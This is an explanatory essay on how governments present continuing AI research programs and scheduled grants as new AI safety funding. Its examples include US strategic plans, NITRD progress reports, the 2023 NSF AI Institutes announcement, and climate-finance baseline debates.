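# Relabeling existing AI research programs as safety funding

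## What relabeling is and what makes safety funding new

Relabeling, also called rebadging, means presenting a continuing research program under a new heading. In public funding for artificial intelligence (AI), the new heading describes the research as serving safe, secure, responsible or trustworthy AI. Governments were already funding much of this research before it had such a heading, including work on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile), cybersecurity, autonomous machines and the ethics of computing. When a budget or press release presents one of these programs as an investment in AI safety, readers can easily mistake it for additional effort.

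Whether safety funding is additional depends on what officials mean by "new" and on the earlier amount they compare it with. Few researchers have studied this question directly in AI budgets. Much of the useful evidence comes from climate finance, where governments and their critics have argued over the same question since at least 2009.

### From request to award

Federal research funding in the United States has a different figure at each stage of the budget process. The president first sends Congress a request for the coming fiscal year. Congress then passes appropriation acts, the laws that let agencies spend, and the sums in those laws are the enacted figures. Agencies later record what they committed or spent, which gives the actual figures. The basic unit of an appropriation is the account, which typically covers a number of activities or projects, according to GAO's *A Glossary of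 Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), the standard list of terms from Congress's audit office. A modest research program may therefore have no sum of its own in the law and appear, if at all, as one activity among many in the tables that accompany the request.

Once an agency has its appropriation, it chooses among proposals and signs grants and contracts. Budget officials call these commitments obligations and call the payments that follow outlays. The Congressional Research Service's *Crosscut Budgets in Ecosystem Restoration Initiatives* compares the sequence to using a credit card: the appropriation is the limit, the obligation is the signed receipt, and the outlay is the payment of the bill. The three can fall in different years, so an agency can sign a grant this autumn with money that Congress appropriated last year.

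Planned spending also differs from actual spending. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the figures in its research plans up to 2029/30 as a guide that will not necessarily match the outturn, the British term for actual spending. In the United States, even the amounts Congress grants for AI research are hard to establish. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a US policy group, found no standardized, timely and accurate reporting of these amounts, and relied heavily on budget requests for its account of five years of AI funding. A trend based on requests can differ a good deal from what laboratories received.

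A budget line is the smallest unit of spending that a government publishes every year, so outsiders can track it over time. Announcements are harder to track because the officials who write them choose the period, scope and timing. In June 2025 the UK government announced a total covering several years in *Transformative £86 billion boost to science and tech to turbocharge economy*. That October, DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* set out long-term funding for individual research bodies. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) explains that the October plans followed from sums that departments had received in the June settlement. Adding the two figures together would therefore count much of the same money twice.

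A crosscut is a total that officials assemble by asking many agencies how much of their spending serves one theme. It counts money that agencies already have or have requested. The Congressional Research Service notes that crosscuts have no standard design and that agencies may disagree about which projects are "related" to a goal. A narrow crosscut includes only programs that legislators authorized for that goal, while a broad one includes everything that supports it, whatever its primary purpose. The same cybersecurity program can therefore count toward a broad total but not a narrow one.

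### Four things that "new" can mean

Suppose a government runs a program, here called Secure Code, that pays university teams $40 million a year to find flaws in widely used software, some of it machine-learning software. It could describe any of these as a new investment in AI safety:

- Secure Code's budget rises to $50 million, and the extra $10 million pays more teams to do the same work. This is more money.
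- The budget stays at $40 million. As old grants expire, the agency puts $5 million into a laboratory that attacks AI models to learn how they leak private data, something nobody in the agency did before. This is a new activity.
- The teams keep their grants and their techniques, but the agency tells them to examine only software that runs AI models. Existing money now has a changed purpose.
- The teams carry on exactly as before, and next year's budget lists the program as Secure and Trustworthy AI. Only the name is new.

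Only the first of these increases government spending. A new laboratory or a change of target can still matter a great deal to someone who cares about AI safety, perhaps more than another $10 million for the old work, but it displaces other work. In the examples, grants expired or ordinary software went unchecked. Renaming alone is pure relabeling. A real announcement can combine a new name, a small increase in funding and some redirected work.

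Redirected money is the easiest kind to mistake for new money, because what it funds really has changed. In July 2020 Rishi Sunak, then the UK's finance minister, announced a jobs package worth up to £30 billion. The jobs measures were real, but according to The Week's *Up to a third of Rishi Sunak's £30bn Covid package*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, found that at least £8 billion, and up to a third of the total, would come from trimming or cancelling earlier plans.

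### New compared with what

Funding is new or increased only relative to a baseline, the earlier amount it is compared with. Suppose that last year the government requested $48 million for Secure Code and the legislature enacted $40 million, and that under an older five-year plan, funding was to reach $50 million by now. This year the government requests $46 million.

| Baseline | Amount | How a request for $46 million looks |
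|---|---|---|
| Last year's request | $48 million | A cut of 4% |
| Last year's enacted sum | $40 million | A rise of 15% |
| Last year's enacted sum plus 3% inflation | $41.2 million | A rise of 12% |
| The earlier plan for this year | $50 million | A shortfall of 8% |
| Zero | $0 | A $46 million investment |

All five descriptions are accurate. For programs that Congress funds annually, GAO defines the federal baseline as the most recently enacted appropriation adjusted for inflation, which is the third row. A press release with a single total in its headline uses the last row, usually without stating this.

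The UK's £86 billion research settlement shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Spending Review 2025*, Smith's analysis for the research charity Wellcome, reports that annual research spending would rise from £20.4 billion in 2025/26 to £22.6 billion at the end of the four-year period. Repeating the 2025/26 budget four times would have cost £81.6 billion, so only about £4.4 billion is an increase, and inflation absorbs roughly all of it. The settlement looks worse against earlier plans. A previous government had aimed to reach £22 billion a year in 2024/25 and then moved the date to 2026/27; the new plans moved it to 2029. Hillman (2025), in *Bouquets or brickbats*, compares the budget with the size of the economy. If the economy grows at all, a budget that only keeps up with inflation is a shrinking share of it. Hillman does not oppose flat settlements, having worked in government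 on the 2010 one, which did not even allow for inflation. The founder of Research Fortnight, a publication on research policy, gave the science minister a bouquet after that settlement because researchers had expected much worse.

Climate negotiators had a harder version of this problem. At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised "new and additional" money to help poorer ones deal with climate change but never said what it would be additional to. *Baseline for trust*, a briefing from the International Institute for Environment and Development, reports that poorer countries feared donors would relabel ordinary development aid, divert it, or deliver only what they had already pledged. In *Keeping a Big Promise*, Stadelmann, Roberts and Michaelowa compared eight possible baselines on criteria such as environmental effect and political feasibility, and considered only two workable. One counts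 only "new funds", and the other counts whatever exceeds a level of development aid that the parties fix in advance as business as usual. When they applied the definitions to the first round of Copenhagen pledges, the new and additional share ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the baseline.

Later work gives the same spread for money that donors had already reported. CARE's *How much climate finance is 'new and additional'?* finds that 46% of 2018 climate finance was above what rich countries gave in aid in 2009, but only 6% was above their old promise to give 0.7% of national income. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021), in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?*, also started from 2009 but counted more kinds of finance, including export credits. All development finance had grown by $43.6 billion, so they concluded that at most 55% of the reported $78.9 billion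 of climate finance could be new. The two estimates that start from 2009 differ by nine points because they count different kinds of spending.

Their method suits safety research well, since it doesn't require judging which projects really concern the climate. If labeled spending grows by more than total spending, some of the growth must have come from money already in the total. Japan reported more than $9 billion in climate aid for 2018, while its total direct aid to other countries had barely risen since 2009. The method cannot separate a changed purpose from a changed name, and Mitchell and colleagues write of money "reallocated or re-badged" without distinguishing the two. It also assumes that spending would otherwise have stayed at its 2009 level. If a government kept a program only because of the new theme, some of that money is additional in a way that comparing totals cannot detect.

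The most informative baseline for a yearly safety budget is usually the last enacted sum, adjusted for inflation and covering the same programs. An earlier plan is the right baseline for checking whether a government kept its word. Either is better than none, but governments are slow to supply one. Mitchell and Wickstead (2024), in *Baselines for the New Climate Goal*, still called the missing baseline a major shortcoming of the 2009 climate target fifteen years after governments set it.

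### Who gains from a new label

Relabeling a program gives ministers something to announce. In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012) studied how members of the US Congress claim credit for spending in their districts. They found that voters responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money claimed. This applies only loosely to research budgets, which are very different from spending on local roads and bridges. But if it holds even in part, a minister does better with voters by announcing the same settlement three times than by announcing it once, and renaming a program provides another occasion to announce it.

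Relabeling lets agencies protect programs they want to keep and claim a share of growing budgets. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) traces how this worked for nanotechnology, a word that covers a wide range of research on very small structures. Scientists, and the funding agencies that sided with them, used such terms as what the paper calls a "sales proposal", while policy makers wanted a recognizable problem to justify their budgets. Some research centers already had the word in their names, and more added it after President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative in 2000. Governments then compared their nanotechnology funding totals and argued that they must not fall behind, which gave each of them a reason to count more research as nanotechnology.

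Grant holders have the clearest motive to relabel. Using data from the US National Institutes of Health, Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that moving scientists to even slightly different topics requires a substantial amount of funding. Adding a paragraph to a proposal takes almost no effort. But relabeling can also backfire. Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026) quotes a scientist at the US Department of Agriculture describing a project on growing plants without soil that "really didn't have anything to do with climate change". Staff had labeled it climate research to satisfy the Biden administration, and the next administration eliminated it because of that label. This is one anonymous account, but it shows a risk that people who adopt a fashionable label may not have considered.

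None of this requires anyone to mislead. Research on software flaws can serve banks and AI developers equally well, so an official who counts it under both themes is reporting accurately each time. Reporting rules can also exaggerate totals. Many donor countries report climate finance with a tagging system from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They count the full value of a project whose main aim is climate and between 30 and 100% of the value of one where climate is a secondary aim. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the OECD did not originally design the tags to measure progress toward the 2009 target. A civil servant who fills in the form correctly therefore still helps to exaggerate the total. Auditors of nanotechnology spending ran into a similar difficulty.

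A label can also become accurate after it is adopted, so someone who looks only at the year of a renaming can miss the change. The Dutch research consortium NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, presented its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to tie much of its program to energy, water, health and food, and according to Rip and Voß, politicians pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on questions about the risks of nanotechnology.

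### Why the answer matters

People use funding totals to argue about whether governments are doing enough. SCSP compared roughly $3 billion of annual US spending on AI research with a national commission's target of $32 billion, and concluded that the government should spend much more. Those figures cover all AI research, but people can use totals for safety research in the same way. An official can cite fast growth in funding labeled as safety to answer critics who say that public safety research is falling behind the technology. If the growth came from renaming existing programs, it doesn't answer them, because the same people are doing the same work.

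The latest total may still be accurate. If the old cybersecurity grants were always relevant to AI safety, the earlier totals were too low, which makes the calculated growth rate too high.

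## How government reports gather continuing programs under a safety heading

US officials have twice published a list of federal AI research programs arranged under the headings of a national strategy. Each time, the White House first issued the strategy, and an interagency working group then asked what each agency was doing under each heading. The agencies matched their programs to the headings, and the group published the result as evidence that the government was carrying out the strategy. None of this requires new money, and a program can be listed without its researchers doing anything differently.

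The more recent list is the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), published in July 2024 and subtitled *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*. The word "trustworthy" was new. The *2016–2019 Progress Report*, published in November 2019 by NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing and networks, was subtitled *Advancing Artificial Intelligence R&D*. In April 2025, under a new administration, NITRD (2025) asked the public how the government should rewrite the strategy behind the 2024 report.

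### How a strategy becomes a list

The headings go back to October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan named seven strategies, and Strategy 4 was "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems". Officials wrote in the opening letter that the plan set no research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to pursue priorities that suited their missions and budgets. The planners had also drawn on data that the White House budget office had requested from every agency funding computing research. They presumably knew a good deal about the work under way, so it isn't surprising that existing programs fitted the headings.

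Later administrations kept the headings and added to them. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), an update from the first Trump administration, listed eight strategies. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), published that May, officials judged the 2019 strategies broadly still valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. They also changed "AI research" to "fundamental and responsible AI research" in Strategy 1, on long-term investment, and left Strategy 4 unchanged. The 2016 planners had already used "trustworthy" to describe the AI systems they hoped Strategy 4 would produce. In 2024 officials put the word in the title of the progress report, where it applied to programs under all nine strategies.

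An interagency working group on AI collects the programs. NITRD says the group gathers information from experts across 32 agencies, guided by the nine strategies. Twelve people wrote the 2024 report, and eleven of them worked for agencies whose programs it covers. Those eleven were well placed to describe the work accurately, but they also had an ordinary interest in seeing their own agencies well represented.

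For the matching step, the group made a table with 21 agencies across the top and the nine strategies down the side. An X stands for "some level of effort". If two of the grants in Secure Code, the invented software program, dealt with AI models, its agency could truthfully put an X beside Strategy 4, and that X would look the same as one from an agency that spent its whole research budget on AI safety. An X also has no date, and the agency could have entered it in 2019 and again in 2024 for the same two grants.

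NITRD also keeps a searchable directory of more than 220 AI-related grant programs, which users can filter by strategy. An earlier version of its web page described the strategies as those in the 2019 plan, while the later version refers to the 2024 progress report. Because the strategy headings had barely changed, the office could tie the directory to the new document without changing most of the entries.

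Programs can be only very loosely related to the headings they appear under. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) uses the same format for all federal computing research, listing agency programs under priorities. Under a priority on the design of future networks, it lists work by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on using machine learning to date collarbone fractures in infants. Under another, on making wireless networks secure, it lists an NIH project that uses mobile technology to help children sleep longer and so avoid obesity. Neither entry concerns AI safety, but both show that a heading is not a reliable guide to a program's content.

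Finally, the reports present the listed programs as a response to the strategy. In an official catalog, NITRD describes the 2016–2019 report as covering activities that "directly address the R&D challenges and opportunities noted in" the 2019 plan. The 2024 report contains nearly the same sentence about the 2023 plan. A program that ran through both periods could therefore count as directly addressing both plans without any change in its work.

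### The programs under Strategy 4

The 2024 report lists 20 entries from 11 agencies under Strategy 4. The other ten agencies in the table left that row blank, so officials did not claim safety work for every agency. But readers can't tell from the entries whether a program is new, because they give no start dates or funding amounts.

The 2019 plan has a short sidebar of recent government efforts under the same heading. The table below compares eight of the 20 entries with that sidebar. Each entry's purpose comes either from the agency's original announcement or call for proposals, or from what officials said in 2024.

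| Entry in 2024 | Start | Stated purpose | In the 2019 sidebar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | August 2017 | Keep checking that machines which learn remain safe and work correctly | No |
| TrojAI (IARPA, with NIST) | December 2018 | Detect hidden behavior planted in AI models | Yes |
| Consultation on AI accountability (NTIA) | April 2023 | Collect views on audits and certification of AI | No |
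| Semantic Forensics (DARPA) | Not given | Identify manipulated video | No |
| Software Verification and Validation (NASA) | Not given | Check software for space exploration and aviation | No |
| Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (NSF) | Not given | Protect the security and privacy of computer systems | No |
| Research network on privacy technology (Energy Department and NSF) | Not given | Bring together researchers working on privacy and security in AI | No |
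| US AI Safety Institute (NIST) | After the 2023 plan | Support the development and use of safe, trustworthy AI | No |

DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, funded Assured Autonomy and stated its aim long before the 2023 plan, so the aim could not have been written to suit that plan. When DARPA (2017) announced the program on August 16, 2017, it said the goal was to make autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles and drones more predictable. Two days later, in the call for proposals, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), DARPA asked for better ways to design and test machines that learn, so as to guarantee their safety.

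The program addressed a real technical problem. Engineers normally establish that a machine is safe before anyone uses it, assuming it will not change afterward, but a machine that keeps learning does change. On its program page, DARPA proposes "continual assurance," in which engineers would provisionally judge a machine's safety at the design stage, then monitor and update that judgment as the machine and its surroundings change. By the time of the 2024 report, the program had demonstrated a system that warns landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. In eight test flights, the system gave no false alarms and missed no objects.

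Assured Autonomy was safety research from the beginning, so it belongs under Strategy 4. But DARPA cannot have started it in response to a plan that the White House published almost six years later.

TrojAI has a similar history. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in December 2018 to counter attackers who tamper with an AI model's training so that the model misbehaves later. The 2019 plan names IARPA as the program's source. The 2024 report lists it under NIST, the federal standards agency, which runs a public contest for the program on IARPA's behalf. A reader comparing the two lists by agency might well mistake it for a new NIST program.

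Other programs moved to another heading or dropped out. The 2019 sidebar includes GARD, a DARPA program announced in February 2019 to defend AI models against deliberate deception. In 2024 officials reasonably listed it under Strategy 5, on shared data and test environments, because it had produced a public testbed, a benchmark dataset and other tools. The Transportation Department's guidance on automated vehicles came first in the 2019 sidebar, but the department had no entry under Strategy 4 in 2024. Anyone who measured federal safety research by comparing the two lists would count GARD as a loss and Assured Autonomy as a gain, although DARPA had announced both by early 2019.

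Assured Autonomy, TrojAI and a consultation by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that works on telecommunications policy, are at least three of the 20 entries in 2024 that predate the 2023 plan. NTIA opened its consultation only about a month before the plan came out, so it is weak evidence about long-running programs. The true number of earlier programs is almost certainly higher than three, because the nuclear weapons agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs both write that they "continue" the work they describe. The entries for Semantic Forensics and for NASA's software checking also include results already obtained, among them a video detector with an average precision of nearly 90%.

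Four more entries appear to be recent programs, most clearly the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The others are the research network on privacy, a Homeland Security project on countering attacks that involve AI, and a pilot that would let researchers use AI on sensitive data. The descriptions of the remaining nine entries don't make clear whether the programs are new or continuing. The agencies had the start dates, and a column listing them would have resolved this.

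### How well the programs fit the heading

A program's age doesn't determine whether it belongs under a safety heading, so its relevance to AI safety needs a separate check.

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, one of the largest programs at the National Science Foundation (NSF), is the nearest real counterpart to Secure Code. In the 2024 report, officials say that the program is not specific to AI. They include it because some of its projects concern AI systems, such as work on detecting faked media and making models less likely to invent facts. Four months later, the budget supplement listed the same program under the priority on secure wireless networks, with a description that mentions only cybersecurity and privacy. Both listings are accurate. A reader who counted the whole program as AI safety research would include a good deal of ordinary computer security, and the description in the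 2024 report is too short to show how much.

NASA's entry has the same ambiguity. Its engineers use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. NASA describes such checks as vital for AI systems and for engineered systems in general. The methods are useful for AI, but the agency would need them for spacecraft even if modern AI did not exist.

Semantic Forensics fits the safety heading less well. The program looks for signs that someone has altered a video, such as lips slightly out of sync with a voice. That may protect the public from people who misuse AI, but it doesn't make any AI system safer or more secure. Privacy technology falls in between. The Energy Department funds methods for learning from several institutions' datasets without exposing the private information in them. A hospital would reasonably regard this as part of making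 AI safe to use, but a researcher worried about losing control of a powerful AI system probably would not.

Some entries are not research programs. NTIA lists a consultation that drew 1,476 comments, which is useful policy work. NIH lists the work of an advisory committee, and Veterans Affairs lists its efforts to fit safety and security into its own rules for AI. Officials had set out to report "programs and activities", so they were entitled to include these. But anyone who counts the 20 entries as 20 research investments overstates the number.

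The 2019 plan called for more investment in "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", and warned that an AI system's programmed goals might not match what its programmer intended. None of the 20 descriptions in 2024 mentions that problem. The closest entry is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which requires rigorous evidence that a system meets its safety specification. The program may have funded relevant work that its one-paragraph description leaves out. But because the safety heading also covers video forensics and hospital data, it gives a poor idea of how much the government spends on any particular safety problem.

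### Progress report or response to a plan

The 2024 report has a good defense against the charge of passing off old programs as new. It is called a progress report and covers a period that began in 2020, three years before the 2023 plan, so continuing programs belong in it. It states that it is "not meant to be exhaustive" and that it leaves out some small and classified work. It also points out "noteworthy continuity" in AI research strategy across several administrations, which would be a strange choice if the aim were to make old work look new.

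The progress report also states that it emphasizes efforts undertaken since the 2023 plan. An older program can meet that condition if its researchers produced notable results after May 2023, and omitting those results would make the report worse.

In the same passage as the remark about continuity, officials describe the overall picture as "a comprehensive response to the 2023 Strategic Plan update". This wording is a problem because calling a program a response implies that the plan had some effect on it. The list gives reasonable evidence that most of its entries are aligned with the plan, in the sense that they deal with the same subjects. To show that they were a response, officials would have needed to say what agencies started, enlarged or redirected after May 2023. They did so for a few entries, such as the AI Safety Institute. For the others, the evidence is equally consistent with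 agencies carrying on as they would have anyway, which the 2016 planners had expressly told them they could do.

The earlier report has the same weakness, though without the word "trustworthy". According to MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds*, it highlighted 23 agencies and described their activities as "responsive to and well-aligned with" the national plan. The plan was five months old, but the activities went back to 2016. The White House press release, reproduced in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), presents the work as delivering on the Trump administration's strategy, although some of it had begun under President Obama. Similarly, Assured Autonomy and TrojAI began under President Trump and later appeared in President Biden's report. Administrations of both parties have presented earlier programs this way, which suggests that the practice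 comes more from the report format than from any one administration's interest in safety.

Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019) called the earlier report's discussion of AI ethics "far from specific". Homeland Security, for example, was "applying and extending" its existing tools to keep AI from treating people unfairly. The article complains that officials did not explain how the department applied those tools or whether they worked. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the department had really changed the tools' purpose or only relabeled them.

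### From a list of programs to a claim about growth

In the 2024 report's boldest claim, officials wrote beside a chart of federal spending on AI research that growth since fiscal 2018 "reflects the federal government's commitment to advancing safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI". The program list cannot support this claim, even if every entry under Strategy 4 is accurate and belongs there.

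The chart covers all unclassified federal AI research, of which safety is one part. It divides the money into Core AI, meaning work mainly about AI, and the AI Crosscut, meaning AI work that agencies report under other categories (with no Crosscut figure for 2018). Neither is a safety category, and Core AI can include both work to make a model more powerful and work to test whether it is safe. The chart also doesn't divide spending among the nine strategies, so it doesn't show whether funding for Strategy 4 rose or fell over the period.

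The total can also include a wide range of programs under the other strategies. Strategy 1 includes a DARPA program that develops AI for air combat and a Census Bureau pilot that finds new housing in satellite images. Strategy 5 includes Homeland Security research on how to make artificial data for training airport baggage scanners. Few readers would think of these programs as investments in AI safety, though all of them may be worth funding and the people running them may take great care over reliability. Yet growth in spending on such work would be part of the increase that the sentence attributes to a commitment to safe AI.

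Officials could reply that trustworthiness is something all federal AI research should have, rather than a separate subject with its own budget. The 2023 plan gives this some support. Its revised Strategy 1 calls for fundamental research that makes AI more reliable and helps people measure and manage the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images. If agencies did apply such a standard to every project, a larger AI budget would fund more research that meets it.

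Evidence that they did would include new conditions on grants, or projects that agencies turned down for failing to meet them. A list of programs sorted by subject contains no such evidence. If officials assume that every AI project advances trustworthy AI, their statement about growth will be true whenever the AI budget rises, even if the government cuts every program under Strategy 4 and spends the savings on air combat.

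## How scheduled awards are announced as new safety investment

Readers expect an announcement, unlike a progress report, to be news. On May 4, 2023, the White House announced "new actions" to promote responsible innovation in AI and protect people's rights and safety. One of them was $140 million from NSF for seven new National AI Research Institutes, under the heading "New investments to power responsible American AI research and development". The institutes were new, but NSF had published the amount, the number of institutes and their subjects almost nineteen months earlier, and officials had already announced one of the seven in January.

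### A competition on its own timetable

NSF opened the National AI Research Institutes program on October 8, 2019. In its first call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), NSF invited universities to apply under six themes, the first of which was "Trustworthy AI." Each institute is a group of researchers at several universities who share one large grant. The program launched seven institutes in 2020 and eleven in 2021, according to the list in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024).

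NSF issued the call for the next round on October 8, 2021. *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021) listed an "anticipated funding amount" of $140,000,000 and an estimated seven awards. It set six themes, with two institutes for education and one for each of the other five. Each institute would receive $16 million to $20 million over four to five years.

NSF also published a timetable. Full proposals were due in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reviewers would question the finalists that winter, and NSF would announce the winners in about April 2023. Most of the institutes would start work on June 1. The White House made its announcement on May 4.

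NSF had warned that the scheduled awards depended on the availability of funds, so the May statement did tell universities something they could not have been sure of in 2021. But it did not report a decision to spend more on safety in response to that spring's alarm about AI.

### What the seven institutes were for

NSF described the institutes in its own release the same day. The table compares those descriptions with the themes of the 2021 call.

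| Institute and lead university | Theme in the 2021 call | Stated purpose in 2023 | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS, Maryland | Trustworthy AI | Study what trust in AI looks like and involve the public in designing AI systems | NSF, NIST |
| ACTION, UC Santa Barbara | Cybersecurity | Use AI to anticipate and counter attacks on computer networks | NSF, Homeland Security, IBM |
| AI-CLIMATE, Minnesota | Climate-smart agriculture and forestry | Curb climate effects and improve carbon accounting on farms and in forests | Agriculture Department |
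| ARNI, Columbia | Neural and cognitive foundations of AI | Connect progress in AI with research on the brain | NSF, Defense Department |
| AI-SDM, Carnegie Mellon | Decision making | Help emergency managers and health officials decide under uncertainty | NSF |
| INVITE, Illinois | AI-augmented learning | Build classroom tools that support persistence, resilience and collaboration | NSF, Education Department |
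| AI4ExceptionalEd, Buffalo | AI-augmented learning | Screen children for speech and language difficulties | NSF, Education Department |

One institute falls under the trustworthy theme. Its $20 million award, reported in the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), is 14% of the $140 million. Purdue University's *NSF funds institute to research AI-powered cybersecurity* gives the same figure for ACTION, so counting cybersecurity as well brings the share to 29%. The other awards must have been about the same size, because NSF capped each award at $20 million and seven awards can reach $140 million only if all are at the cap.

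ACTION's place in a safety total is doubtful. NSF wanted AI that defends computer networks, and it warned applicants that proposals mainly about "general work in adversarial ML/AI" were unlikely to qualify. Adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers fool or corrupt AI models, is much closer than network defense to what most people mean by making AI secure. But NSF listed protecting the institute's own AI tools from tampering as a possible topic, so some of ACTION's $20 million may have paid for that.

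The neuroscience institute is even harder to classify as safety research. In the call, NSF hoped that research on the brain would guide AI "to abilities and levels of performance comparable to that of humans", which is a goal for more powerful AI. Knowledge of the brain could conceivably also make AI easier to understand, and a Defense Department official quoted in the NSF release hoped for systems both "more capable and trustworthy". But if the grant had to go in a single category, that category would probably not be safety.

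A generous definition of safety funding would also include some of the money for the education institutes, because NSF required applicants in that theme to address algorithmic bias, transparency, security and data privacy. No budget document shows how much of those grants went to protecting children from bad software and how much went to building the software. So 14% is a reasonable figure for money whose main stated aim was trustworthy AI, and any higher estimate is a matter of judgment.

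### How the round came to look larger and newer

The awards looked like new safety investment in large part because of when they were announced. The White House released its statement on the day that Vice President Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of their products. There is no sign that anyone held the awards back for the occasion, since a four-day slip is minor in a competition lasting a year and a half. But someone reading the statement that day would easily have taken the $140 million for a response to those risks.

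Announcing the institutes alongside other measures strengthened that impression. The statement also included a public test of leading AI models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and draft rules for the government's own use of AI. Both dealt directly with risk but had no sum attached, so the institutes' funding was the only dollar figure in a package about responsible AI. Fox Business' *White House announces plan for 'responsible' AI use* described the package as a plan to promote responsible use that included $140 million for research institutes. That description is accurate, but few people would guess from it that the money included an Agriculture Department grant for carbon accounting on farms.

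The White House also left out how long the money had to last. NSF planned for an average of $4 million a year per institute, or $28 million a year for all seven, of which $4 million was for the trustworthy theme. Agencies commit such grants in installments. Maryland's institute began with $2.25 million and had reached $17.19 million by September 2025, according to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record. HigherGov's *AI Institute for Agent-Based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation* shows only about $8.3 million for the Santa Barbara institute by August 2025. These records may omit money that partner agencies paid separately. Installments can also vary from year to year. The Agriculture Department put $8 million into the Minnesota institute in 2023, planned nothing for 2024 and requested $4 million for 2025.

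A running total can mislead in the same way. NSF wrote that it and its partners "have now invested close to half a billion dollars" in the network. That figure covered every round since 2020 and included installments that agencies had not yet committed. Spectrum News 13's *White House stakes position on AI, Harris meets with tech leaders* (2023) presented it as a pledge to bring investment in AI research "up to $500 million over 25 institutes", although 18 of those institutes already existed.

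Finally, officials announced some of the money more than once. NSF had planned an earlier start for the institute serving learners with disabilities, and on January 9, 2023, New York's senators and a local congressman announced that the University at Buffalo had won it. *Schumer, Gillibrand, Higgins Announces $20 Million* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2023) linked the award to the CHIPS and Science Act, which expanded NSF. The larger budget may have made the award easier to afford, but Congress passed the law about two months after full proposals were due. The University at Buffalo (2023) announced the grant again on January 10, presenting it as help for a nationwide shortage of speech-language pathologists.

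In May 2023 the same $20 million was announced as part of a new investment in responsible AI. Anyone adding up the press releases from January to May would count it twice and get $160 million for a round worth $140 million. On April 2, 2024, Senator Schumer and the director of NSF visited Buffalo for the institute's launch, according to AI Institutes' *NSF Director and Senate Majority Leader Launch AI Institute* (2024). The Spectrum's *Senator Chuck Schumer celebrates federal AI funding for UB with campus visit* describes the ribbon-cutting and reports that officials first announced the grant in January 2023. One award thus gave politicians three occasions to take credit, as one would expect from Grimmer and colleagues' finding about voters.

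NSF made this mistake avoidable by noting, at the end of the Buffalo entry in its release, that the institute was "previously announced in January 2023". The White House statement has no such note.

### How readers took it

Eight days later, three researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy group, published line-by-line comments on the statement in *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (Drexel and Fist, 2023). None of the three treated the institutes as a large safety program. Drexel welcomed them as a way to train AI workers and boost AI in important sectors. His colleague Josh Wallin said the sum might be a "drop in the bucket" compared with the $3.2 billion or more that the government had spent on AI in fiscal 2022, but thought the institutes could help coordinate the research community.

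A missing duration can mislead even a careful reader. Wallin compares several years of grants with one year of spending, which makes the round look like more than 4% of the federal total. At $28 million a year, it was under 1%. The correction helps Wallin's argument, since the round was a smaller share of federal spending than the comparison suggested.

Fist wrote that research on making AI safe was far behind research on making it more capable, and that government funding might help. The obvious next step was to work out how much of the $140 million would go to safety research, but none of the three did this or mentioned the 2021 call. Judging by the themes, the answer would have been a discouraging one institute in seven, plus parts of some others.

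People who mainly feared that advanced AI might kill people on a vast scale had less to welcome. To them, most of the institutes were irrelevant, and the neuroscience one might even hasten the danger. Ethics and the inclusion of marginalized groups are central to TRAILS, the Maryland institute, so it could look to them like a social justice project with a technical name. That judgment is too harsh, because the institute's award record also describes tools to make AI systems more robust and easier to understand. Those are standard concerns of technical safety research, although they fall far short of a plan for controlling a system more capable than its makers.

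### What the White House could say in its defense

The awards were new grants for seven new institutes, which expanded the network from 18 institutes to 25. The cybersecurity program in the 2024 progress report, by contrast, was an existing project that had been relabeled. The Maryland institute has funded safety-related work. Ventsias (2026) reports that it chose five more small projects in August 2026, including one on making autonomous drones safer.

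Officials were also open about what the other institutes were for. The White House statement says that they would seek breakthroughs in "climate, agriculture, energy, public health, education, and cybersecurity", so a reader who finished the paragraph would know that this was a broad research program.

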